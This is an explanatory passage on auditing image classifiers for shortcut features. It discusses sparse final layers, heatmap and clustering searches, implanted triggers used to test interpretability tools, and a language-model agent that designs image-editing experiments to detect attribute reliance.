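The last layer of a ResNet-50 gives every class a weight for each of 2,048 numbers, so any short list leaves out something that affects the score. Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, dealt with this by changing the layer. They kept the rest of the network and fitted a new last layer in which most of the weights are zero, then used crowd workers to study what people could learn from the features that remained. In its simplest form, such a fit minimises

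classification error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights).

A larger λ increases the penalty on each nonzero weight, so training keeps a weight nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. If a class ends up with 20 nonzero weights, a person can look at all 20 features and know that no others contribute to that class's score.

The new network is a different classifier, however. Suppose two units both respond to graffiti, and the original last layer gives each a weight of 1. The sparse layer may give one a weight of 2 and drop the other. An auditor would correctly find that the sparse network uses graffiti, but would be wrong to conclude that the original ignores the second unit. If graffiti improved accuracy only slightly, the penalty might remove it altogether, and the auditor would miss it even though the original network still relied on it. The auditor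 should therefore measure any shortcut found this way again in the original network, or treat the sparse version as the network to be deployed.

### Why the two bodies of evidence differ

The ImageNet searches succeeded, but the experiment's attempts to find the planted cues in X-rays and dog photographs mostly failed, even though those cues were much stronger than most natural shortcuts. Which images people got to see probably explains much of the difference.

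Adebayo and colleagues advise that heatmaps can confirm reliance on a visible cue if the image contains the cue and the heatmap explains the class associated with it. The cause-for-concern measure excludes such images by design. SpRAy covers every training image of a class, so if the network learned a cue from that class, some of those images contain it.

An auditor who samples a few photographs falls in between. Bird feeders appear in 15 percent of the hummingbird pictures, so ten random pictures include at least one feeder with a probability of

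1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80.

For a cue in 1 percent of the pictures, the figure is about 0.10. Someone can also see a cue without noticing it, as happened with the aeroplane padding.

Expertise and time also matter. The people who ran SpRAy had developed it, knew what artefacts tend to look like, and could return to a puzzling cluster as often as they liked. The 200 participants were judging a classifier rather than searching a dataset, and only a quarter of them worked in machine learning.

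The ImageNet papers show that discovery is possible, but they report only the shortcuts the search found, and nobody knows how many it missed. Adebayo and colleagues could count failures because they chose the cues in advance. The two results are compatible, since a method may lead experts to a dozen real shortcuts in ImageNet and still miss most of those in another network.

Testing a dataset-wide search on planted cues, with analysts who do not know what the cues are, would narrow the gap. Each cue should appear in only part of its class, for the reason given above, and some of the networks should have no planted cue.

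### Agents that run their own experiments

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested interpretability tools by implanting triggers in ImageNet networks. Triggers are patterns that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. Researchers know exactly what a tool should find when they implant a trigger, but like the backdoor in CIFAR-10, it may be much easier to find than a natural shortcut.

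*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses a language model to propose cues and test them without human help. The agent receives a network and a target, such as "vase". It can find the highest-scoring images in a dataset, generate new images, edit existing ones, and check the network's score for each. For example, to test whether a network's score for suits depends on colour, it can recolour a suit and compare the scores.

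Once the agent settles on an answer, a separate copy of the language model writes descriptions of two sets of images. Both show the target, but only one set includes the suspected cue. An image generator produces the pictures, and the agent compares

gap = average score with the cue − average score without it.

If the gap is below a threshold, the agent examines the images that did not fit and starts again. In one example, its first hypothesis was that a network for teddy bears favoured educational settings. The highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so the agent revised its hypothesis. The limit is ten rounds, and most runs finish in two to four.

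To test the agent, the researchers built 130 object recognition models with known answers, covering 18 kinds of reliance, such as colour, background and the sex of the person in the picture. These are not networks that learned a shortcut from data. Each one combines two detectors, one for the object and one for the cue:

score = object detector's score, if the cue is present

score = (1 − α) × object detector's score, if the cue is absent.

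The paper calls α a multiplication factor but also states that a higher α means stronger reliance, so α must be the share of the score that is lost. If α is 0.8, a bird model that relies on beaches and gives a bird on a beach a score of 0.9 would give the same bird in a forest 0.18. If there is no bird, the model returns a low random score.

The agent did significantly better than versions without self-checking, and its answers improved with more rounds of it. This is encouraging because the agent had to name the cue itself. But the benchmark is easier than ImageNet. Every model has exactly one planted cue, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report a shortcut in a model that has none. The cue also changes the score in the same clean way every time, unlike the carton watermark.

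A language model might also guess some of the answers without running any experiments, because the planted cues imitate known weaknesses of vision models. Flowers, for example, are an obvious guess for "vase". The researchers partly guard against this by including unnatural cases, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman is wearing the suit. A direct control would be to ask the same language model to guess from the target's name alone, and to count only improvement over that guess as evidence of discovery.

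The agent also examined two widely used models. It reported that CLIP's image encoder recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. The researchers describe both dependencies as previously unknown. The agent's own comparison of images with and without the cue supports these findings, but because each image is newly generated, a picture without a crosswalk may also show a smaller pedestrian or a busier street. Editing only the crosswalk out of real photographs would be a stricter test. It is also debatable whether the classroom is a shortcut, since little else in a photograph shows that somebody is a teacher.

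The agent learns only by changing images and reading scores, which is also how researchers establish that a network relies on a shortcut. Because it never looks inside the network, it is a good baseline for the methods in the earlier sections. If the agent finds at least as many shortcuts as an analyst with heatmaps or latents, in the same time and with no more false alarms, then access to the network's activations has not helped with discovery.

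ImageNet would suit that comparison well. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer language models would probably design better experiments. But they are also more likely to have been trained on text about the watermark on cartons. Hiding the class names would help, because the agent could then identify a class only by testing it.
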